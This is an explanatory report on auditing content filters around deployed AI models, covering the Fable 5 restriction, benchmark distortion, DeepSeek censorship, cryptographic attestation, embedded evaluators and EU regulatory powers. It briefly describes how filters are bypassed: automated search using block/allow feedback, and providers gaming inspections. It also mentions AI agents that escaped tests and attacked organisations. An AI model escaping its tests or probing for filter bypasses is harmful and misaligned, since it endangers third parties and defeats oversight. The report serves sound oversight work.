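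The restriction also seemed to conflict with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how the model should behave. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the constitution tells Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is not doing so. (This is a different document from the constitutions that engineers use to train classifiers.) Anthropic trained the model towards that ideal, then added software that steered it away from that ideal. A regulator who checked only the training documents and the trained model would have found them consistent.

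Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. In the statement that Willison reproduces, the company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one can cover a narrower range of requests, so it could launch sooner with very few false positives. The explanation is believable, and the visible version did have a drawback. The company warned Goldman that users might see more mistaken blocks while it refined the classifiers.

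On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card. The changelog records that an earlier version described different safeguards, and the section on the model's welfare keeps some of the context, but anyone who wants the original wording on how the restriction worked has to find an old copy or a quotation. Press coverage had already confused the details. Quiroz-Gutierrez's report describes the original restriction as a switch to a less capable model, although the passage had explicitly ruled that out.

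Anthropic disclosed the restriction, but only deep in a long document. Forethought worries more that a company could do something similar without disclosing it, perhaps for a single political party or person, and switch it off before anyone noticed. There is no evidence in the Fable case that Anthropic did this, but the methods it named would work just as well for that purpose, and governments could press companies to use them.

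### When a benchmark measures a different model

A visible fallback can also mislead evaluators, because software usually collects the answers and may ignore the notice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent organisations' tests of Fable 5 at launch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, automatically passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log entry. An evaluator who saved only the answers would have credited all of them to Fable 5.

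The testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. With fallback on, the model scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the model scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The difference of 37.62 percentage points means that about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score came from Opus 4.8. Both scores are useful to customers, who may or may not have fallback on, but neither measures how well Fable 5's own weights can answer the questions.

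Vals AI's overall index barely showed the problem, moving only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A regulator who relied on the index would conclude that fallback hardly mattered, although a chemist looking at the GPQA results would conclude that it mattered a lot.

On long tasks, the switch can happen partway through. Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work with software tools, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of its tasks and that Opus 4.8 then took over some of them. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8. The weaker model probably explains some of the gap, but the two groups contain different tasks, so difficulty could explain some of it too.

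The API's default setting distorts scores in the other direction. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on eight sets of medical questions. On six of them, the model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions. The highest rate was on a test of rare-disease diagnosis, where it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases.

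MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, shows how one model can get three scores:

| How the evaluator treats the 222 refused questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 79.7% |
| Leave them out | 96.6% |
| Send them to Opus 4.8 and assume its usual 95.0% accuracy | About 96.3% |

The first two scores are Okonkwo and colleagues' results, and the third is an estimate. Leaving out refusals is less fair than it looks, because it compares Fable 5's results on a selected set of questions with other models' results on the full set. The selection was far from random, since 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic science part of the exam.

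Okonkwo and colleagues expected flagged questions to go to Opus 4.8, based on their reading of Anthropic's launch documentation. They checked all 1,945 refusals, and every one listed Fable 5 as the model. They had used the API, where flagged questions go to another model only if the developer turns on fallback. Their test was sound, but they had expected the rules for a different way of accessing the model to apply.

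Such results also go out of date quickly. The study appeared in July, shortly before Anthropic's retrained classifier sharply reduced biology fallbacks. The same test would probably have given a much higher raw score a month later, with no change to the main model.

The rules on storing logs affected who tested the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 at launch because Anthropic's rule would have required storing the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

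### What DeepSeek's app adds to its weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also runs a chat service, so outsiders can look for restrictions in both places.

For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested DeepSeek and four other Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They sent 80 politically sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeated each test five times, and recorded the traffic between the browser and the company's servers. Across the services, they found separate blocking of questions, web-search results and replies. In some cases, a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before an error message replaced it or the browser failed to display it. The model had answered the question in those cases, so the restriction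 was in the service and not in the weights.

DeepSeek and three of the other services blocked questions very consistently, but across the services, filters blocked replies much less consistently when the same question was repeated. An inspector who asks each question only once could therefore miss a filter on replies.

Other restrictions are in the weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found political restrictions in R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, that persist when people run it on their own machines. The researchers collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly, after removing any that one of three other models flagged as harmful. R1 explicitly refused 2.7% of these prompts and answered the other 97.3% with a stock statement favourable to China. An inspector who counted refusals would have missed nearly all of these cases. The study doesn't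 show how often R1 restricts political questions in general, because the researchers kept only prompts that triggered a restriction.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) adds evidence that R1 suppresses information while it writes. For nearly all of the 99 most frequently censored topics, R1's reasoning contained more of the topic's keywords than its final answer. Some of that difference is expected, because final answers are often shorter than the reasoning before them.

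To find the cause of a refusal, an inspector can send the same prompt to the app and to a private copy of the model. If only the app refuses, the cause is in the service, perhaps a filter or a system prompt. If both refuse, the model's weights are enough to explain the refusal, though the app may also have a filter. The comparison works only if both use the same version. Combining the two studies doesn't quite provide this comparison, because Ablove and colleagues tested a service running DeepSeek-V3, while Naseh and colleagues concentrated on R1.

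Testing only through a cloud service can leave it unclear whether the model or the service restricted an answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes for sensitive prompts, which suggests a filter on the server. For other prompts, the study couldn't fully separate the service's restrictions from the model's own. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says outsiders face this problem with every closed model. The provider can help by letting an inspector compare systems, as Anthropic could by giving access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

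### Confidential access and publication

Providers have good reasons not to publish everything about their filters. UK AISI's automated attack needed only to see whether the filter blocked or allowed each prompt. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could run the same search privately, without paying for queries or losing accounts. A detailed policy or an exact threshold would reveal less, but it would still help an attacker find requests that fall just short of being blocked.

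The logs can contain medical questions, legal documents and trade secrets, and the people who wrote them may have had no say in whether an official reads them.

These arguments against publication are much weaker against confidential access. Anthropic already has outside evaluators test special versions of its models, including some without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. Such a version would be more useful to an attacker than knowing a filter's threshold. If a company can safely share it with selected testers, it can probably share its filter settings with an inspector.

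Much of what an inspector needs from the logs is in fields that contain no conversation text, such as the time of each request, the classifier's version and score, the threshold in force and the action taken. If the text is needed, an inspector could read a limited sample under controlled conditions.

Each additional person with confidential access could leak something, and a company that chooses its own testers can also choose what they examine. Forethought therefore wants companies to make public commitments as well. They could publish a "system spec" covering the whole deployed system and pledge not to alter answers through undisclosed, selective interventions. An employee who discovered such an intervention would then have a specific broken promise to report. Forethought admits that these pledges give fairly weak protection and expects outside verification to follow.

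A company can tell users that a restriction exists and which subject it covers without revealing how the classifier detects that subject. Anthropic began doing this when it made the AI-development restriction visible. The public also needs to know what a confidential inspection found, and to hear it from the inspector, not only from the company, as with CAISI's tests of Fable 5.

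## How could an inspector test a filter and confirm it is the one in use?

An inspector can measure how well a filter works by testing it. Tests alone can't show that the public's requests go through the same filter, with the same policy and threshold, so the inspector also has to confirm this before vouching for the filter.

### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or probabilities. White-box access gives full access to the system, including its weights. Outside-the-box access means access to information about the system, such as training data, code, deployment details and the developer's own test results. The paper covers whole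 AI systems, but the same levels apply to a filter.

An ordinary account gives an inspector black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every informative audit needs this access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. But Casper and colleagues point out that an inspector with only black-box access can't study a filter separately from the rest of the system, including the model's refusal training.

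Paired tests can separate the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. The inspector sends the same requests twice, once with the filter on and once with it off, which requires the provider's help. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prohibited requests, the model refuses 950 and answers 50 with the filter off, and only 5 get an answer with it on. The filter stopped 45 of those 50, or 90%. An inspector with an ordinary account would see 995 refusals and might credit the filter with a 99.5% success rate. The same test with harmless requests reveals mistaken blocks. Models can answer the same request differently each time, so the inspector should repeat every pair.

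If the inspector also gets the classifier's scores and the threshold, they can see how close each request came to the threshold. Two filters with a threshold of 0.80 might both block all 100 test requests. If the first scores every request above 0.95 and the second scores 30 of them between 0.80 and 0.82, a small change in wording could get some of those 30 past the second filter. The inspector can also use the scores to calculate misses and mistaken blocks at any other threshold without rerunning the test, and so check a provider's claim that a stricter setting would block too much.

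With access to the filter's weights, an inspector can calculate how each change to a text would affect its score, and use this to search for failures. Casper and colleagues consider such attacks more efficient than black-box ones, and resistance to them better evidence of robustness. The inspector can run any analysis on the system without being able to copy its weights, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. The written policy and the training data can reveal gaps that a sample of requests might miss, such as a prohibited category with no training examples in Hindi.

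Only production logs record what happened to real users, including whether the filter ran on their requests and what followed when it flagged one. Outsiders can't collect this evidence themselves. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that researchers can study a social network from its public posts, but only the user and the provider see a chatbot conversation.

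In practice, inspectors rarely get most of this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. Deployed systems are also harder to test than bare models. Anka Reuel, an AI evaluation researcher at Stanford, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that testing a whole system instead of a model adds many more sources of variation in the result. For a filter, these include the account, the system prompt and the surface.

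### How many clean tests are enough?

If a filter lets through a share p of prohibited requests, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 63,000. To get back to 1 in 100,000, the inspector would need about 474,000 tests in total, with no further failure.

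Someone also has to judge whether the answers that get through are harmful. With this many tests, software will do most of the judging, and if it misses half of the harmful answers, the true bound is twice as high.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If the inspector creates 300,000 requests by rewording 300 basic ones, they may learn little more than they would from 300 tests.

The bound also holds only for the mix of requests in the test. If 290,000 of the requests were in English and 10,000 in Hindi, the average failure rate for that mix is below 1 in 100,000, but the bound for Hindi alone is about 1 in 3,300. If half of a service's prohibited requests are in Hindi, the overall bound is about 1 in 6,700.

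A new version of the filter needs new tests. Even a perfect result for Fable 5's biology filter in June would have been weak evidence about the retrained one in August. An inspector can rerun the old requests on the new version, but a provider that has seen those requests may have trained the filter on them.

The bound is least useful for assessing deliberate attacks, because attackers don't pick requests at random. If one prompt in 10 million gets past a filter, 300,000 random tests have a 3% chance of including such a prompt. An attacker can use each refusal to choose the next attempt, as UK AISI's automated search did. Random tests can estimate how often a filter misses ordinary prohibited requests, but the inspector needs red-teaming to learn how much work a deliberate attack takes.

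### When the provider knows who is testing

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box audit results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the provider treats the auditor like any other user.

A provider can recognise an inspector from the account name, payment details or network address, and give that account a stricter threshold or a larger classifier. It can also tighten the filter for everyone during the week of an announced test. If it knows the test requests, it can train the filter on them. Casper and colleagues warn that developers with information about a test can change a system's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

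An inspector can check whether a provider treats the inspector's declared account differently by sending similar prohibited requests from accounts that the provider doesn't know are the inspector's. If the filter misses 2 of 1,000 requests from the declared account and 12 of 1,000 from the undeclared ones, the gap is probably real. If the filter treated all the accounts equally, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The gap wouldn't prove deception, because providers adjust their filters to an account's history for legitimate reasons. The undeclared accounts should therefore resemble ordinary customers' accounts, and the inspector should afterwards ask the provider for the settings that applied to each account. The provider may ban accounts that send so many prohibited requests, so the inspector needs plenty of spare accounts.

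Users can help by donating their conversations. The inspector can repeat a donated request from the declared account and compare the results, or look for replies that the approved filter should have stopped. Belli expects audits that depend on donations to be very difficult and slow. Donors are also a biased sample, because a student whose biology question Fable 5 blocked may be glad to share it, but someone who obtained weapons instructions won't be. Donated data is therefore better for finding mistaken blocks, or failures in conversations about mental health, than for measuring dangerous misuse.

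Unannounced repeat tests can catch a provider that tightens its filter only for the inspection. Five checks on random days have a 97% chance of including a weak day if the filter is weaker on half of all days, but only a 41% chance if it is weaker on one day in ten. In the second case, the inspector needs about 30 checks to reach 95%. Belli cites food regulation as a model, in which national authorities take samples and test them against legal criteria that the companies did not write.

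### Hashes and change logs

Repeated tests can catch some substitutions, but an inspector would prefer direct evidence of which filter is running. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. The inspector can record the hashes of the classifier's weights, the written policy and the settings, then calculate them again at the next visit. Matching hashes prove that the provider has presented the same files, but not that its servers are running them.

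A signed change log extends this over time. Whenever the provider changes the filter, it adds an entry with the date, the new hashes and the hash of the previous entry, then signs the result. If the provider later alters an old entry, the hashes after it no longer match. The provider could rewrite the whole log, so the inspector should keep a copy of the latest hash. The inspector can then detect changes to the history recorded up to that point, but not filter changes that the provider never recorded.

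An ordinary computer can hash a small classifier in seconds, and the log needs only a few lines per change. Even so, no major provider appears to publish such a log for its filters.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation connects the fingerprint to a running program. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operating system can't read. The hardware calculates a hash of the program it loads and signs a report containing that hash.

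Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied this to filters around AI agents:

1. The developer puts an open-source filter and its settings into a program that handles everything the agent receives and sends.
2. The hardware loads this program and calculates its hash.
3. The program then loads the developer's agent, which stays private.
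4. For each request, the hardware signs a document containing the program's hash and a hash of the request and reply.
5. The user calculates the expected hashes from the public code and the conversation, and checks them against the signed document.

Jin and colleagues tested the system by altering the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the reply in 100, and the check detected every change.

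Llama Guard 3 took 547 milliseconds to check a text with the secure hardware and 421 without it. Across all the tasks timed, the increase was between 25% and 38%. Each signed document added about 98 milliseconds and took the user about 5 to verify. The secure computer cost 19 cents an hour to rent instead of one cent. That is 18.5 times as much, but the comparison was with a very small machine. The ratio would probably be much lower for a provider that already runs its classifier on expensive chips.

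These figures don't include the overhead of running the classifier itself in the secure area. Jin and colleagues ran the controlling program there, but it called Llama Guard 3 through an outside company's API. The signed document therefore proves that the program sent the text to that service and handled the verdict as programmed, but an inspector would have to trust that the service ran Llama Guard 3. To verify that, an inspector would want the classifier inside the secure area too.

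Jin and colleagues stress that proving a filter ran does not prove safety. In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe texts. Their method also requires an open-source filter, because users need the code to calculate the expected hash. A dishonest developer can study that code to get round the filter. A provider with a secret filter could let an inspector examine it in confidence and publish only the approved hash, though the public would then have to trust the inspector.

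The hash needs to cover the filter's policy and thresholds as well as its program. A filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard receives its policy at run time, so the operator could keep the approved program and give it a more permissive policy. *KNOX* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents with secure hardware, addresses this by having the hardware sign a hash of the policy together with the inputs from which the software derived it. Proofs cover only the replies they accompany, so a provcould supply them for the inspector's traffic and send everyone else's to another server. To rule this out, inspectors would have to check proofs that ordinary users received.

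The user must also trust the maker of the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on how well the manufacturer implemented the protection and on whether the list of approved hashes is current. Jin and colleagues have made attestation work for a filter in a demonstration bot on the messaging service Telegram. The filters on ChatGPT and Claude do not appear to have comparable attestation.

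### Zero-knowledge proofs and substitution tests

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. A provider could commit to a classifier by publishing a hash of its weights, then prove that this classifier gave a particular text a score of 0.31. The inspector could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. As with attestation, the proof would not show whether 0.31 was a sensible score.

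Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computing power to produce. Jin and colleagues call the amount prohibitive, though they don't measure it, and they chose secure hardware partly for this reason. Even for a filter as small as a linear probe, a complete proof would have to cover the main model too, because the probe uses the main model's activations. There is no sign of a provider using zero-knowledge proofs for a filter on live traffic.

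A provider could save money by replacing the approved classifier with a smaller one. An inspector who has a reference copy of the approved classifier can test for this statistically, without cryptography, by sending the same texts to the copy and to the live service and comparing the verdicts. Borderline texts can reveal a substitution in far fewer requests than ordinary ones. If the two classifiers agree on 99.9% of ordinary requests, a test of 1,000 such requests has a 37% chance of showing no difference. If they agree on only 80% of borderline requests, a test of 20 has about a 1% chance of showing none.

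This requires little beyond the queries, but matching verdicts don't prove that the weights are the same, and a mismatch may come from another filter or from the main model's refusal training. Comparing scores would be much more sensitive than comparing block-or-allow decisions. Researchers have studied substitution mainly for the models behind APIs, and there is little public evidence that anyone has used such tests on filters.

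### Evaluators inside the companies

An inspector who works at the company could look up the classifier's version and threshold on the production servers on any day they chose. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. This would be a large change from 2025, when the non-profit METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report by relying partly on internal documents, written answers and interviews that the company provided.

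Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 18 September. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Under the plan, embedded evaluators would follow training and deployment decisions and speak directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

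Accenture's independence is doubtful. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it thinks pooled or government money should replace this in the long run. The two companies also sell services together. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group in December, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. On the day of the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. The letter also opposed payment that depends on the findings, but there is no evidence that Accenture's payment does.

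METR has stronger terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems in October. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but AFP reports that critics, including David Sacks, question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

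OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the main terms at both companies. Most of the details for OpenAI come from statements by OpenAI and Apollo, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task | Access and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
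| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Red-teaming, alignment and safeguard tests | Early stage in October, with less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
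| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Models and records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI's terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under that rule, an engineer who knew that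 a filter was off on one surface might well stay silent. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing.

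Time also limits what an inspector can check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Several months on site would allow a more careful search.

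The main weakness of these programmes, as checks on content filters, is that they mostly examine other things. OpenAI's four assessments cover how models behave in training and internal use, and none checks the filters on customers' requests. Accenture's safeguard tests at Anthropic come closest, but they had barely begun in October. METR has far better access, but Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR. This protects users' privacy, but it could also keep evaluators from seeing the production logs. Anthropic could resolve much of this conflict by giving METR only the log fields that contain no conversation text, which would be enough to check that the approved filter ran on customers' requests.

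## What can regulators in the EU and the UK demand to see?

Regulators in the EU and the UK can demand information from companies and fine those that refuse, whereas embedded evaluators see what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to show them. The laws regulators use contain little about content filters specifically, so how much of a filter they can see depends on its legal category.

### Where a filter falls in the EU AI Act

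The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. GPT-6 Astra is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built on it. The content filters are part of the system, but the Act's main duty to prevent large-scale misuse applies to models.

A company can't avoid that duty by offering only a chatbot. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and offers that system to others. The exception for some internal uses doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

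Article 55 requires providers of those models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*), including risks from the model's use. If Anthropic relies on a classifier to keep Fable 5 from helping with a biological weapon, the classifier is part of how the company meets this duty, even though it isn't in the model's weights. Providers must also test their models adversarially and report serious incidents. A bypass that a researcher finds before it causes harm probably doesn't count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition requires actual harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

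The EU's voluntary Code of Practice lets providers show that they comply. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* explains that the Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs as one example of a mitigation, along with refusal training and staged release. It calls for mitigations that withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must describe the mitigations, explain why they are adequate and state their limitations.

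The AI Office should therefore know which filters a signatory relies on and what the signatory thinks of them. But the Code sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't require a log of threshold changes, so two companies can both comply and disclose very different amounts of information.

### From questions to access

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the standard documents and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" (European Commission, *Article 91*). This is the Act's broadest power over a filter. The Commission could use it to request the written policy, thresholds, test results, change history and production records, if the company has kept them. It would have to explain why it needs them to judge whether the company meets a duty such as those in Article 55.

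Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself, either because the answers under Article 91 are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

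Article 92 of the EU AI Act grants the Commission access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so a provider could hand over the model and argue that a separate classifier isn't part of it. The article mentions "internal safeguards for preventing systemic risks" only as a subject for an optional dialogue before the Commission requests access. The Commission could reply that it can't judge whether a provider mitigates a risk without testing the mitigation. That argument seems stronger if the provider relies on the classifier in its own report, but it is still unsettled whether the Commission can demand access to the classifier.

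The Commission's procedural rules help its case. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, access may include the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", which is far more than OpenAI gives its embedded assessors. Filters normally run on or beside the hosting infrastructure, so an official with an engineer's access could look up which classifier and threshold were in use. But the rules also refer to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned", so the provider can still object that a filter is not part of the model.

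Providers must also remove constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", so the AI Office could ask for the model with and without its filter and run the same tests on both.

The Commission can also require a provider to disable any logging that would track its access. This would keep the test requests out of the filter's training data. But account-level defences need stored records, so a system without logging may be weaker than the one customers use. Evaluators would also have no log to confirm that the filter ran. They would probably want logging off for some tests and on for others.

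When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but Accenture, which Anthropic pays for evaluation work, might have trouble qualifying.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers that break their duties, give misleading information or refuse access. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Providers have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

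In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It must provisionally find that the provider broke the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

### Powers over the whole system

The AI Office also has powers over some complete systems, which clearly include the filter. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75* makes the Office "exclusively competent" for most systems whose provider also developed the model, such as ChatGPT and Claude's own apps. A new provision, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, gives the Office "all the powers of a market surveillance authority" over these systems. Those powers include on-site inspections, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

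The AI Office has its clearest access to filters under the EU AI Act's rules for ordinary chatbots, which require the least of those filters. An inspection has to check compliance with a duty in the Act, and the duties on an ordinary chatbot are light. For example, the chatbot has to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The rules for high-risk systems are stricter, but the EU has postponed them.

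Intimate images are an exception. Amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July and prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December. The provider of a general image generator may need a working filter to comply, which would give inspectors a direct reason to examine the filter.

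If someone other than the model's developer owns the filter, as Microsoft does on Azure, a different authority may be responsible. National authorities generally supervise such systems, unless they are part of a very large platform or search engine. If an authority investigating a high-risk system can't get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

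### What the Commission has asked for so far

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. In its guidance, the Commission calls informal technical dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where those dialogues aren't enough.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers and covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models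 after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they reportedly included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

If Mondaq is right, we can infer little from the figure of 30 about how many companies had to explain their safeguards. Neither account mentions filters, but a company asked how it monitors the use of its model could well have to discuss them.

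In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. Both companies had briefed officials before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

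Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 partly supports the official, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, but the Act also has exemptions for research.

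Developers often run unreleased models without filters. If the narrower reading prevails, the Commission could ask how a company protects the public version of a model but might have no authority over the unfiltered version used internally.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92 to get access to a model or a filter.

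The AI Office may not have the staff to use its enforcement powers often. Before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. These staff have to cover every leading model and any changes to its filters.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services, and its strictest rules apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot to be given this designation, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026).

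The Commission designated ChatGPT itself, with 159.1 million users, rather than only its search feature. OpenAI had earlier reported 120.4 million monthly EU users for that feature, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", according to PPC Land's summary in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

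The designation doesn't name OpenAI's API or its models, so a shop's chatbot that uses Astra through the API doesn't become a very large search engine. OpenAI could still argue that rules written for search engines fit only the replies that involve a search. But the Commission's investigative powers also cover systems related to a designated service, and a classifier that checks ChatGPT's replies seems to be one, even if the API uses it too.

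OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks to minors, users' well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) quotes Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank Interface, who expects the DSA to widen the risk-management duties OpenAI already has under the AI Act. The wider duties could cover a filter's failure to respond to signs of suicidal intent, which is a risk to users' well-being but may not be a systemic risk under the AI Act. Because fundamental rights include freedom of information, OpenAI may also have to consider which harmless questions its filters block, and whether this differs between languages.

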